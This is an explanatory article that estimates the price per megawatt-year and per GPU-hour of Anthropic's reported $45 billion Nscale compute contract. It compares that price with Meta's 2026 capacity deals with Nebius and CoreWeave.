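# The price of Anthropic's Nscale compute contract compared with Meta's deals with Nebius and CoreWeave

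## What Anthropic agreed to buy and how such contracts work

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, agreed in August 2026 to rent computing capacity from Nscale, a London company that is building a large data centre campus in West Virginia. Anthropic will reportedly pay about $45 billion for about 460 megawatts over six years, or roughly $16.3 million per megawatt per year. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, signed similar contracts during 2026 with two of Nscale's competitors, Nebius and CoreWeave. The prices are hard to compare because the parties publish different parts of their terms and a megawatt may not mean the same thing in each contract.

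Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that rising use of Claude was straining its infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic has since announced computing agreements with Advanced Micro Devices, SpaceX, Google and Broadcom. Forkast counts the Nscale deal as Anthropic's eighth major source of computing capacity.

### What a neocloud sells

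Nscale is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips in data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out AI chips, but they sell storage, databases and much other software too. Neoclouds tend to depend on a few very large customers. Nscale split off from a cryptocurrency-mining business in early 2024, according to *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026). The parent was Arkon Energy, a miner from Melbourne, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. CoreWeave also began in crypto mining, which, like renting out AI chips, involves finding a site with plenty of electricity and filling it with processors.

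Under a compute contract, the supplier provides computers and everything needed to keep them running. The chips are the most expensive part. Those for the Anthropic site are from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, which Nvidia sells in a rack called the NVL72 that holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI). A fast network connects the racks so that thousands of GPUs can work on a single model at once. The supplier also provides the building and cooling, and brings in or generates the electricity. Its staff replace failed parts and keep the machines available to the customer, who uses them remotely.

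The amount of software that comes with the machines varies. Nscale offers "bare-metal" clusters, which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as machines without Kubernetes (a program that spreads work across many computers) or other preinstalled software, so that customers can set them up as they like. The other end of its range is serverless inference, where customers send requests to a model and have no machines to configure. A buyer with Anthropic's engineering staff would presumably want something close to bare metal.

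When a company leases an empty data centre, the landlord supplies the building, the cooling and a connection to power. The tenant buys the chips, installs and networks them, hires the operators and usually pays the electricity bill. The main difference from a compute contract is who owns the chips, which cost more than the building and lose their value much sooner. The tenant bears that loss under a lease, but under a compute contract the supplier bears it and has to recover the cost of the chips from the customer's payments before newer chips make them hard to rent out again. So although building rents and compute prices can both be quoted in dollars per megawatt, they cover very different things, and the compute price should be several times the rent.

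Nscale develops some of its data centres and leases others, as EconoTimes notes, and sells computing capacity from both. Nvidia, a shareholder in Nscale and its chip supplier, backs about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations as a tenant, according to 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*.

Reporters nonetheless call the Anthropic agreement a lease. 李 uses a Chinese term that means a lease of computing power, and Forkast writes of a "rental agreement". That is a fair description, because Anthropic pays to use equipment for a fixed period and owns none of it at the end. Under US accounting rules, a contract is or contains a lease, whatever its title, if the customer controls the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment. A hall of chips that a supplier sets aside for one customer can meet that test. But the word can mislead readers who know the property market, because they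 will picture a building, and $45 billion would be an absurd rent for a building of this size.

### Which megawatts

Companies in this market measure a data centre's size by its electricity use, because power is scarce and electricity use changes less than the number or type of chips inside. A megawatt is a million watts. Bloomberg compared 460 megawatts to what 345,000 American homes draw at any one time, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*.

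The number can refer to IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers, or facility power, which is the electricity for the whole site. Facility power is always larger because it includes cooling and the losses in transformers and cables. Engineers call the ratio of facility power to IT power the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. If the PUE is 1.25 and the 460 megawatts in the Anthropic deal are facility power, only 368 megawatts reach the computers. If they are IT power, the site needs 575 megawatts, and Anthropic gets a quarter more power at the computers for the same money.

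The August news reports describe the 460 megawatts as computing capacity without defining the term. The plans for the campus offer a weak clue. The Anthropic building is one of three that together reach about 1.35 gigawatts (1,350 megawatts). Nscale's prospectus, as 杨 summarises it, gives the campus up to 2 gigawatts of total power when it starts up in the first half of 2028. If the 2 gigawatts supply those three buildings, the 1.35 gigawatts could be IT power, with cooling and losses accounting for the difference. But that difference of 0.65 gigawatts is nearly half of 1.35 gigawatts, more than cooling and losses should take at a modern site. Some of it is probably spare generation, which a campus making its own electricity needs when a turbine is out of service. With enough spare generation, the 1.35 gigawatts could equally be facility power.

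### Take-or-pay, and what counts as a contract

Neoclouds usually sell large blocks of capacity on take-or-pay terms, which natural gas suppliers used long before them. The customer must pay for the capacity the supplier makes available, even if it goes unused. In its filing for a stock market listing, Nscale says these contracts give customers a predictable fixed price and give Nscale long-lasting cash flows, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026).

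Anthropic pays for the capacity Nscale makes available, whether or not it uses it. Spread evenly over six years, the payments would come to about $620 million a month. If Nscale has all 460 megawatts running and Anthropic uses only half the chips, Anthropic still owes $620 million. If Nscale has only half the capacity ready, Anthropic owes roughly $310 million. Take-or-pay therefore puts the risk of weak demand on the customer and leaves the risk of late or faulty delivery with the supplier. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave whenever they like, so weak demand is a real risk for the company.

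The Anthropic agreements follow this pattern as far as their terms are public. Nscale's collections depend on delivery and on the service staying available, and under one of the agreements the service term for each block of capacity begins only after Anthropic has accepted that block, as EconoTimes reports from the filing. Acceptance normally means that the customer has tested the machines and agrees that they work. Where this rule applies, six years means six years per block. If Anthropic accepts the blocks over the course of twelve months, payments run for about seven years from the first to the last, and a delay moves the money later without reducing it, so long as the contract stays in force. (Anthropic can end it if Nscale misses certain milestones.)

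Total contract value is the sum of all the payments a supplier expects to receive over a contract's life if both sides meet every condition. It is much larger than revenue, and a supplier can report it years before any chip is switched on. Nscale's total includes active contracts, under which it already provides the service, and agreements it has signed but not yet begun to fulfil. On 31 August 2026 the total was $103.4 billion, of which $2.6 billion, or 2.5%, was active. Eight months earlier the total was $38 billion, of which $500 million was active. Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million.

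Anthropic's $44.6 billion contract makes up about two thirds of the $65.4 billion in contracts that Nscale added between the end of December and the end of August. Microsoft accounts for another $43.8 billion of Nscale's total under several agreements that run as late as 2033, and the two customers together make up about 85% of everything Nscale has signed, according to 李's account of the filing. In early August, before the Anthropic deal, Nscale had about 25,000 chips running out of nearly 289,000 active or contracted, according to The Next Web.

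### From Microsoft to Anthropic

In January 2026, a developer called American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp) presented plans for the Monarch Compute Campus, a 2,250-acre site in Mason County, West Virginia, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Monarch stood out because it had a state certificate for a microgrid, a local electricity network with its own power plants. Many data centre projects wait years for a connection to the public grid, and a campus that generates its own power can avoid most of that wait.

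On 17 March Nscale (2026) announced that it had signed an agreement to buy AIPCorp, and with it the campus, which it said could have more than 8 gigawatts of on-site power. The investment firm 8090 Industries backed both companies. It was one of AIPCorp's two sponsors, and in the same month it led Nscale's $2 billion funding round with the Norwegian investment company Aker.

Also in March, Microsoft signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to 1.35 gigawatts at Monarch, with Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree on, and unless it contains binding clauses, it commits neither of them to buy or build anything. Microsoft withdrew in the summer of 2026, Forkast reports. As late as 21 August, SiliconANGLE still described Microsoft as the campus's anchor tenant and wrote that it had "commissioned" the 1.35 gigawatts. Anyone who adds up announced data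 centre capacity from press reports will often make the same mistake.

Microsoft remained one of Nscale's two largest customers after leaving Monarch, buying capacity at other sites. In April, OpenAI also withdrew from Nscale projects in Norway and Britain. Microsoft took its place in the Norwegian project, and Google planned to do so in the British one, according to 李. So far Nscale has found new customers for the capacity others gave up, in a year when nearly every AI developer was short of it.

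Anthropic replaced Microsoft at Monarch within days of that SiliconANGLE article. Nscale and Anthropic signed four agreements on 25 August. By the next day Bloomberg, CNBC and Reuters, citing unnamed sources, had reported a six-year term, about 460 megawatts and a price of about $45 billion. The capacity would be in the first of the three planned buildings, and the chips would begin to come online in late 2027. Anthropic's binding contract covers about a third of the capacity Microsoft had considered under its earlier, non-binding letter.

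### What the companies have confirmed

Anthropic declined to comment in August, and the first confirmation of the contract came from Aker, an Oslo-listed investor whose second-largest holding is Nscale. Aker said in a regulatory announcement that Nscale had won a contract worth about $45 billion, but did not name the customer. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* reported the contract as fact but attributed the claim that Anthropic was the customer to a person familiar with the matter who had spoken to Reuters.

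The name became official on 18 September, when Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed a Form S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A company must file this registration statement before it sells shares to the American public, and it is legally liable for false statements in it, which makes an S-1 much stronger evidence than a press release or a remark to a reporter. Nscale disclosed the four agreements of 25 August in the filing and put the potential payments at up to about $44.6 billion.

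That figure is within 1% of the $45 billion reported in the press, so the sources who spoke to reporters in August had the price right. The words "up to" make it a ceiling, which Nscale reaches only if it delivers all of the capacity and keeps it available for the whole term. The reason for having four agreements instead of one is less clear, but suppliers sometimes divide a large order so that each block of equipment can secure its own loan. The rule that each block must be accepted before payment falls due applies to one of the four agreements, not to the whole $44.6 billion.

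Anthropic confirmed the relationship a month later, when it published a prospectus for its own listing in late October. *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes extensive obligations to Nscale. After Nscale updated its own filing in mid-November, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) still gives $44.6 billion for the Anthropic contract and $103.4 billion for all of Nscale's contracts. It adds that Nscale had yet to secure the money to build the Anthropic site.

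The parties to the deal have thus publicly confirmed that it exists and what its maximum value is. The 460 megawatts and the six-year term are less certain, because they come from the August reports, which relied on unnamed sources. That uncertainty affects any annual price per megawatt, which is calculated by dividing the value in a securities filing by these two press figures. There are still reasons to trust the press figures. Several news organisations reported the same terms, the price they reported proved accurate, and 460 megawatts is very close to a third of the 1.35 gigawatts planned for three buildings.

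The start date is less certain. The August reports put it in late 2027, but Nscale's prospectus gives the first half of 2028 for the campus's start-up. Both dates could be right if Nscale switches on the first racks well before the site reaches its planned power. Or the sources may have given reporters the hoped-for date, while Nscale's lawyers preferred a safer one.

### The talks about a second building

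In October Bloomberg reported that Anthropic and Nscale were discussing another deal. CNBC, citing a person familiar with the talks, said it would be for a 460-megawatt data centre at the same West Virginia site and would be worth about $45 billion. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* also reported the talks. CNBC described this as a separate agreement from the August contract, though the figures closely match. Similar sizes would be expected if Nscale is putting up three similar buildings.

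The companies do not appear to have signed the second agreement. EconoTimes noted that neither had announced one by 20 October, and Anthropic declined to comment on the talks. Accounts of Nscale's updated filing in November still put Anthropic's contract at $44.6 billion, as did 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese report of 4 December that Nscale was considering delaying its listing until the first quarter of 2027. A contract signed in the last few weeks might not have been reported yet, though one of this size would be hard to keep quiet while Nscale is preparing to sell shares.

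Anthropic and Nscale have not yet signed a contract for the second building, so that deal is slightly less firm than Microsoft's 1.35-gigawatt deal was in the spring, when Microsoft had a letter of intent. If the two companies sign on the reported terms, Anthropic will have committed up to about $90 billion to Nscale for some 920 megawatts, at the same price per megawatt for both buildings.

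## Working out the price per megawatt-year

A megawatt-year is one megawatt of capacity that a customer can use for one year. Anthropic will have about 460 megawatts for six years, or 460 × 6 = 2,760 megawatt-years. The price of one is the total divided by that number:

price per megawatt-year = total contract value ÷ (megawatts × years)

The $45 billion reported by the press works out to about $16.3 million per megawatt-year ($45,000 million ÷ 2,760 megawatt-years). The $44.6 billion ceiling in Nscale's filing gives about $16.2 million.

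The rounding in "about 460 megawatts" affects the price more than the gap between those two totals does. If the true capacity is between 455 and 465 megawatts, the price is between $16.1 million and $16.5 million per megawatt-year. The design size is probably 460 megawatts, because the proposed second building is also that size. An exact third of the campus's 1.35 gigawatts would be 450 megawatts, which would raise the price to $16.7 million.

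An error in the contract length would change the price more. The same $45 billion would be $19.6 million per megawatt-year over five years and $14.0 million over seven. The six-year figure comes from unnamed sources, but it would be typical for Nscale, whose contracts run for 5.7 years on average, according to investor documents described in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*.

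### The same price per year and per kilowatt-hour

Spread evenly, $45 billion over six years is $7.5 billion a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so Anthropic would pay about $856,000 for each hour the whole building is available. Dividing that by 460,000 kilowatts gives $1.86 per kilowatt of capacity per hour.

The $1.86 per kilowatt-hour is more than 20 times what large industrial customers in the United States pay for electricity, which is very roughly 8 cents. Most of the $1.86 has to pay for the chips, the network, the building, the staff and the interest on Nscale's loans. At 8 cents, running 460 megawatts at full power for a year would cost about $320 million, or 4% of the annual payment. If the 460 megawatts are IT power and the site draws 575, the electricity would cost about $400 million, or a little over 5%.

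Paying twice the usual rate for electricity would barely change the price of a supplier's computing, but a year's delay would push back $7.5 billion of payments. This largely explains why Nscale chose a campus that generates its own power, even if that power turns out to be expensive.

Anthropic pays for unused capacity too, so the price per kilowatt-hour consumed is even higher. If the machines draw 80% of their rated power on average, the price is about $2.33.

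### If the 460 megawatts include cooling

The $16.3 million is the price per IT megawatt-year only if the 460 megawatts are IT power. If they are facility power and the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.25, the contract contains 368 × 6 = 2,208 IT megawatt-years at about $20.4 million each. The corrected price is the base price multiplied by this ratio, so at a very efficient site with a ratio of 1.1 it would be $17.9 million.

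The available sources leave it unclear whether the 460 megawatts is power for the chips alone or for the whole site. In March Nscale (2026) announced a plan to deliver "1.35GW of NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 GPUs" at the campus, which, taken literally, is power for the chips. But 杨, relaying Bloomberg's report of the August deal in *Anthropic再砸450亿美元，上市前加速“囤算力”*, describes the 460 megawatts as a supply of electricity, which sounds more like the whole site. Neither text was written to settle an engineering question, so both are weak evidence.

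Published capacity figures for another Nscale site, its campus in Ward County, Texas, are inconsistent. When Nscale announced a loan of up to $1.85 billion for the campus, it specified about 275 megawatts "of IT load". *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 200 megawatts for the same site and loan. Facility power cannot be smaller than IT power, so the two numbers must describe different stages of the project, or one of them is wrong. Dividing the loan by the megawatts gives $6.7 million per megawatt with Nscale's figure and $9.3 million with Deutscher's.

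The number of chips Nscale plans to install is better evidence than the wording, and it suggests that the megawatt figure refers to IT power. This argument depends on the power draw of a single chip, which is given below with the price per GPU-hour.

### If the capacity arrives gradually

Nscale will bring the building's 460 megawatts online in blocks. Whether this affects the price per megawatt-year depends on when the six years end.

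If capacity grows evenly from nothing to 460 megawatts over the first year and the contract ends six years after the first machines start, Anthropic has half the capacity on average in the first year and all of it for the other five. That equals 5.5 years at full capacity, or 2,530 megawatt-years. If the $45 billion total covers only that much service, each megawatt-year costs about $17.8 million. With a two-year build-up, the price would be about $19.6 million.

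One of the four Anthropic agreements gives each block its own six-year term. If the other three do the same, Anthropic still receives 2,760 megawatt-years despite the build-up, and the price stays at $16.3 million per megawatt-year. If the other three have fixed end dates, the price would be between $16.3 million and $17.8 million for a one-year build-up.

### Discounting and prepayment

Money that arrives in six years is worth less than money today, so it may seem that the $45 billion should be discounted before calculating the price. At an interest rate of 8% a year, six annual payments of $7.5 billion, each made mid-year, are worth about $36.0 billion on the day the service begins. Dividing that by 2,760 megawatt-years gives $13.1 million per megawatt-year.

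That figure is misleading because it discounts the payments but not the computing they buy. Anthropic receives the sixth year of computing in the sixth year, when it pays for it. Economists who compare power stations discount both the payments and the output, and call the result a levelised price. Discounted at the same 8%, the 2,760 megawatt-years become about 2,210, and $36.0 billion divided by 2,210 is again $16.3 million. As long as Anthropic pays evenly for capacity as it receives it, discounting doesn't change the price per megawatt-year at any interest rate.

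Payment timing matters when the customer pays before or after receiving the service. Suppliers who need cash for chips sometimes ask for part of the price in advance. If Anthropic paid a tenth of the total, $4.5 billion, one year before the service began, and Nscale deducted it evenly from later bills, the headline price would still be $45 billion. But Nscale would have the use of that money for years before earning it. At a discount rate of 8%, the contract would be worth as much to Nscale as an ordinary one at $16.9 million per megawatt-year. Paying in arrears would make the contract worth less to Nscale.

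Nscale describes its take-or-pay contracts as having a fixed price, and if inflation runs at 3% a year, the payments in the sixth year will have about 14% less purchasing power than those in the first. Anthropic gains from that if it can raise its own prices in the meantime. A comparison with other fixed-price contracts of similar length doesn't need to adjust for inflation.

### What the total includes

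Some suppliers of computing capacity include electricity in their price, and others bill the customer for it separately. If Anthropic pays for power on top of the $45 billion, the price per megawatt-year rises from $16.3 million to about $17.0 million, because one megawatt running all year uses about $0.7 million of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the 460 megawatts are IT power, Anthropic would also pay for the electricity used in cooling, which would bring the price to $17.2 million.

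At Monarch, Nscale has to buy fuel and maintain the generators rather than pay an ordinary utility bill that it could pass on to Anthropic. It could include those costs in a fixed price and take the risk that fuel gets more expensive, or charge Anthropic for fuel at cost. The choice changes the price per megawatt-year by about 5% either way, so this is one of the less important unknowns.

The filing's "up to" could matter more. Nscale could collect less than the full $44.6 billion, but only some shortfalls would change the price of a megawatt-year. If it delivers 400 megawatts instead of 460 and Anthropic pays in proportion, the contract shrinks but the price of a megawatt-year stays the same. The same is true if Anthropic does not have to pay for hours when the machines are out of order.

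The ceiling may instead include money for things other than the basic capacity, such as optional services or an early-delivery bonus, which Anthropic might never order or owe. If these made up a tenth of the $45 billion, the capacity alone would cost $14.7 million per megawatt-year. Ceilings in long contracts often include such items, though there is no sign that this one does. The Energy Mag notes that Nscale has not disclosed how much of its contract value depends on construction milestones, the availability of capacity or other conditions.

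### What the filing settles

Nscale's filing gives the maximum contract value, which sets the upper limit for the numerator, and explains how capacity builds up under one of the four agreements. Press coverage of the filing does not make clear whether the 460 megawatts include cooling, whether Anthropic pays anything in advance, or who pays for fuel.

These gaps are less troubling because nearly all the possible corrections would raise the price. Facility power, a gradual start with a fixed end date, prepayment and separate electricity bills would each make Anthropic's true price higher than $16.3 million. Only a longer term or a ceiling that includes extras would make it noticeably lower. So $16.3 million is probably near the bottom of the range.

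### From megawatts to GPU-hours

Customers who rent smaller amounts of computing usually pay by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Anthropic pays $1.86 per kilowatt of capacity per hour, so its price per GPU-hour is $1.86 multiplied by the number of kilowatts each GPU needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

One way to estimate that number is from the power draw of a rack. Estimates published before the Vera Rubin NVL72 went on sale put its draw at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on how hard the operator runs the chips. Each rack has 72 GPUs, so that is 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, which gives a price of about $4.90 to $5.90 per GPU-hour. But a data centre also has separate racks for storage and network equipment. If these add a tenth to the power of the GPU racks, the price rises to $5.40 to $6.50 per GPU-hour.

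Data Centre Review reports that about 430,000 Vera Rubin GPUs are planned for the campus's 1.35 gigawatts, which works out to about 3.14 kilowatts per GPU without any assumption about racks. At that density, the 460 megawatts in the Anthropic building would hold about 146,500 GPUs in some 2,035 racks. At $7.5 billion a year, Anthropic would pay $5.84 per GPU-hour, or about $3.7 million a year per rack.

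This method works whichever kind of megawatt Nscale means, as long as it means the same kind for one building as for three. It also helps show whether the 1.35 gigawatts include cooling. If they were facility power and the site used 1.25 times as much as its computers, only about 181 kilowatts would be left for each rack and its share of storage and networking, which is less than the lowest estimate for the rack alone. If they are IT power, each rack and its share of the other equipment get about 226 kilowatts, which fits the estimates. Facility power at a very efficient site, with a ratio of 1.1, would leave 205 kilowatts, which would just about fit too. The $20.4 million figure therefore looks too high, and $17.9 million is a more realistic price per IT megawatt if the 460 megawatts include cooling.

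### A check from Nscale's order book

The growth of Nscale's order book gives another estimate of the number of chips. In early August, Nscale had nearly 289,000 GPUs active or contracted, including 194,000 Vera Rubin chips, according to The Next Web. The total in its September filing was 461,000. If all of the roughly 172,000 added GPUs were for Anthropic, the price would be $4.98 per GPU-hour.

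The larger count, 461,000 active and contracted GPUs, already includes the chips that are running. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), reporting on the November version of the prospectus, counts 50,000 active GPUs within it. Deutscher writes that Nscale has 25,000 GPUs deployed and "another" 461,000 active and contracted, which would make 486,000 in all. The August figure also includes running chips, so the correct difference is 172,000. The August figure is the less reliable of the two because it predates Nscale's public filing.

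Some of the 172,000 chips are for other customers. Deutscher reports that Figure AI, which develops humanoid robots, agreed at about the same time to rent up to 100,000 GPUs from Nscale. If the count included all of those, only 72,000 would be left for Anthropic, and the price would be almost $12 per GPU-hour. Each chip would also have more than 6 kilowatts, twice what it can use. So Nscale must have counted far fewer than 100,000 chips for Figure AI, perhaps because most of them are options that Figure AI has not yet taken up.

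The growth in Nscale's capacity allows a rough estimate of how many of the 172,000 chips went to Anthropic and how many to others. Nscale's capacity was 831 megawatts in early August, and EconoTimes reports 1.37 gigawatts active and contracted at the end of the month. Anthropic's 460 megawatts would be 85% of that increase of about 539 megawatts. If Anthropic got the same share of the chips, it would have about 147,000, leaving about 25,000 for others.

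The contract values give the same estimate. Nscale's total contract value rose from about $51 billion to $103.4 billion over those weeks, and Anthropic's $44.6 billion is also 85% of that increase. If the other new customers pay about the same per chip for about as long, Anthropic has about 146,000 of the new GPUs.

The three methods give prices within 1% of one another, at about $5.80 per GPU-hour. All the numbers come from Nscale, whose planners probably used a single ratio of chips to megawatts throughout, so these don't count as three independent measurements. But the agreement shows that the 460 megawatts reported by unnamed sources is consistent with the totals in the company's filing, which supports using that figure as the denominator.

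### How that compares with rental prices

Market prices for GPUs are hard to use as a comparison because the chips keep changing. In 2025 the smaller neoclouds advertised Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, at around $2 to $3 an hour and the newer B200 at around $3 to $6. Anthropic's $5.80 would be near the top of the B200 range, though larger providers charged more. Those prices are more than a year old and supply has been short in 2026, so they are only a rough guide to what the same chips cost now.

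Nscale's own contracts provide a more recent benchmark. They bring in about $18 billion a year when all of them are running, according to The Energy Mag. Spread over 461,000 GPUs, that is about $4.50 per GPU-hour. This average includes the Anthropic contract and many older chips.

The age of the chips matters because newer ones do more work and use more power. Nscale's first five sites had 25,000 GPUs and 55 megawatts between them, according to ServerNews, which works out to 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. If Anthropic paid the same $16.3 million per megawatt-year for those older chips, each GPU-hour would cost about $4.10. That would be a much worse deal than $5.80 for a Vera Rubin GPU, which is several times as fast. When Nvidia presented the Rubin generation in January 2026, it claimed 3.5 times the training speed of the previous generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. On that measure,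 paying $5.80 an hour for a Rubin GPU is like paying about $1.70 for a Blackwell. Real programs rarely gain as much as a manufacturer's peak figures suggest, but even if Rubin were only 1.75 times as fast, half of what Nvidia claimed, Anthropic would be paying the equivalent of about $3.30, close to the cheapest B200 rates of 2025.

A six-year contract should also cost less per hour than an advertised hourly rate. Someone who rents by the hour can stop at any time, so the supplier has to charge enough to cover the hours when nobody wants the machine. Anthropic pays for every hour for six years, so if it keeps the chips busy 80% of the time, each hour of use costs $7.30. It also risks a Vera Rubin chip renting for far less than $5.80 by 2033, since rental prices for earlier generations fell once faster chips appeared.

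Anthropic's hourly price therefore appears high for a GPU but moderate for the amount of computing it buys. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, and uses 146,500 GPUs throughout.

| Case | Per megawatt-year | Per GPU-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base: $45 billion, 460 megawatts, six years | $16.3 million | $5.80 |
| Filing's ceiling of $44.6 billion | $16.2 million | $5.80 |
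| A tenth of the total is for extras | $14.7 million | $5.30 |
| A tenth paid a year in advance, at 8% interest | $16.9 million | $6.00 |
| Electricity billed separately at 8 cents | $17.0–17.2 million | $6.10–6.20 |
| Capacity arrives over the first year, fixed end date | $17.8 million | $6.40 |
| 460 megawatts is facility power, ratio 1.1 | $17.9 million | $5.80 |
| 460 megawatts is facility power, ratio 1.25 | $20.4 million | $5.80 |
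| Ratio 1.25 and gradual arrival together | $22.2 million | $6.40 |

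## What Meta agreed to buy from Nebius and CoreWeave

Meta agreed to both of its large neocloud contracts of 2026 in March, about five months before Anthropic signed with Nscale. Nebius valued its contract at up to $27 billion, and CoreWeave valued its own at about $21 billion. More than half of the Nebius figure is a guarantee that Meta may never have to honour, and part of the CoreWeave figure comes from an option in an earlier order. Neither company announced the capacity in megawatts, so it has to be estimated to calculate a price per megawatt-year.

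### Nebius: $12 billion of dedicated capacity

Nebius is an Amsterdam company listed on Nasdaq. It was the parent of the Russian search company Yandex until it sold its Russian business in 2024. On 16 March Nebius (2026) announced a five-year agreement with Meta in two parts. In the first part, worth $12 billion, Nebius will reserve capacity for Meta alone at several sites. The machines, which Nebius will start delivering in early 2027, will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the same generation as in the Anthropic building.

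It is unclear when the five years begin. If they began in March 2026, Meta gets only about four years of service, at about $3 billion a year. If they begin with delivery, Meta pays $2.4 billion a year until early 2032. Starting with delivery is more natural for a contract that sells capacity, but Bloomberg's report that Meta would pay "over the next five years" fits the March 2026 start. Nebius left its 2026 financial guidance unchanged, which fits either reading because the service starts in 2027.

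### The $15 billion that Meta may not have to spend

In the second part, Meta promises to buy up to $15 billion of additional capacity over five years in certain clusters (groups of networked machines) that Nebius has not opened yet. Nebius intends to sell this capacity to other customers first, and Meta buys whatever remains.

If Nebius sells all of this capacity to others, Meta pays only the $12 billion for its dedicated machines. If others buy $9 billion of it, Meta buys the remaining $6 billion and pays $18 billion in total. Meta pays the full $27 billion only if nobody else buys any of the capacity. Nebius can count on roughly $15 billion from these clusters in all three cases, which should help it borrow to build them before it finds customers.

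Nebius did not announce what Meta would pay for the leftover capacity. If the two companies fixed that price in advance, it is a minimum price for Nebius, which can sell to other customers when they offer more and to Meta when they offer less. Nebius would in effect hold a put option, a right to sell at a set price. Meta would then receive most of this capacity when computing is cheap and plentiful, and little or none when it is scarce.

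Meta seems to have given the guarantee to get the new chips early. Nebius described the $15 billion commitment as made "in connection with access to" the Vera Rubin machines in the first part of the deal. If so, the guarantee is part of the price of the dedicated capacity, though the $12 billion doesn't include it. If there were a one-in-five chance that Meta would have to take all $15 billion worth when it could rent the same machines elsewhere for 40% less, it would have a one-in-five chance of overpaying by $6 billion. The guarantee would then have an expected cost of $1.2 billion, or 10% of the price of the dedicated capacity. These odds are invented to show roughly how much a guarantee of this size could be worth, and Meta might be glad of the extra machines anyway.

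The guarantee could also be hard to apply. Many cloud customers rent by the month or the hour, so a cluster that is full in 2027 could be half empty in 2029. Nebius did not announce the terms that determine whether Meta would then have to buy the unused capacity.

Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes both parts of the deal correctly, but a price per megawatt-year should use the $12 billion for dedicated capacity rather than the $27 billion in the headline. The other $15 billion is for other machines, so dividing the full $27 billion by the dedicated capacity alone would make the price 2.25 times too high. Adding the capacity of the other clusters wouldn't solve the problem, because Meta may never use them and Nebius has promised Vera Rubin chips only for the dedicated capacity.

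### CoreWeave: a new order under an old agreement

Meta has had a master services agreement with CoreWeave since December 2023. Such an agreement sets the general terms, including liability and termination, and the customer buys capacity by signing order forms. Meta signed its latest order form on 31 March 2026, and CoreWeave (2026) announced it on 9 April as a $21 billion expansion of their relationship.

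According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day, the $21 billion pays for new capacity until 20 December 2032 and additional capacity until 10 April 2032. Meta obtained the additional capacity by exercising an option in a previous order. CoreWeave did not publish separate amounts for the new and additional capacity.

CoreWeave will supply the capacity from several sites and will use some of the first Vera Rubin machines. The wording also allows for older chips. These would most likely be in the capacity that Meta took up through its option, because the order it signed in 2025 was for an earlier generation. The difference in chips therefore makes the CoreWeave total less comparable with the Anthropic contract than Nebius's $12 billion is.

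The announcement describes the capacity as a way for Meta to expand inference, the running of finished models to answer users' requests. Inference can be spread over several sites because each request needs only a few chips, whereas training a large model is easier when thousands of chips are in one place.

CoreWeave did not announce a start date. The contract ends on an unusual date, 20 December, so its term is probably a whole number of years counted from a planned delivery date. The new capacity would then start in December 2026 if the term is six years, or in December 2027 if it is five. Nvidia planned to ship the first Vera Rubin systems in the second half of 2026, so either date is possible. If the whole order is treated as a single block, Meta would pay an average of $3.5 billion a year over six years or $4.2 billion a year over five.

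### When Meta has to pay CoreWeave

Meta has "initially committed" to pay CoreWeave the $21 billion, provided that CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available. The capacity is reserved for Meta, so the order works much like a take-or-pay contract. CoreWeave gives the total as "approximately $21 billion", while Nebius and Nscale give theirs as "up to" an amount, so CoreWeave's figure is the firmest of the three.

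Either company can end the order for cause, which normally means a serious breach by the other side. The filing mentions no right for Meta to end it if Meta needs less computing than it expected. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* (tscsw, 2026) reports that a company seeking to end the agreement over a material breach must first give written notice and a period to fix the problem. CoreWeave removed the length of that period from the public copy of the contract.

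Smaller failures reduce the payments without ending the contract. tscsw quotes the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS, which examined the Meta contract when it rated a CoreWeave loan. Meta can deduct money if the machines are unavailable for longer than the contract allows, but the agency considered the required level of availability "highly achievable". That judgement is especially useful because the blog's author recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured debt and so has a reason to stress the company's problems.

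The public contract also omits the exact availability levels. Neither the announcement nor the April filing gives a payment schedule, so equal annual payments are an assumption.

### The contracts that came before

Meta already had a contract with Nebius worth about $3 billion over five years, according to Morgan Lewis (2025), the law firm that advised Nebius on it. Nebius announced that contract in November 2025 with its third-quarter results. The two Meta contracts together are worth about $15 billion without the guarantee and up to $30 billion with it.

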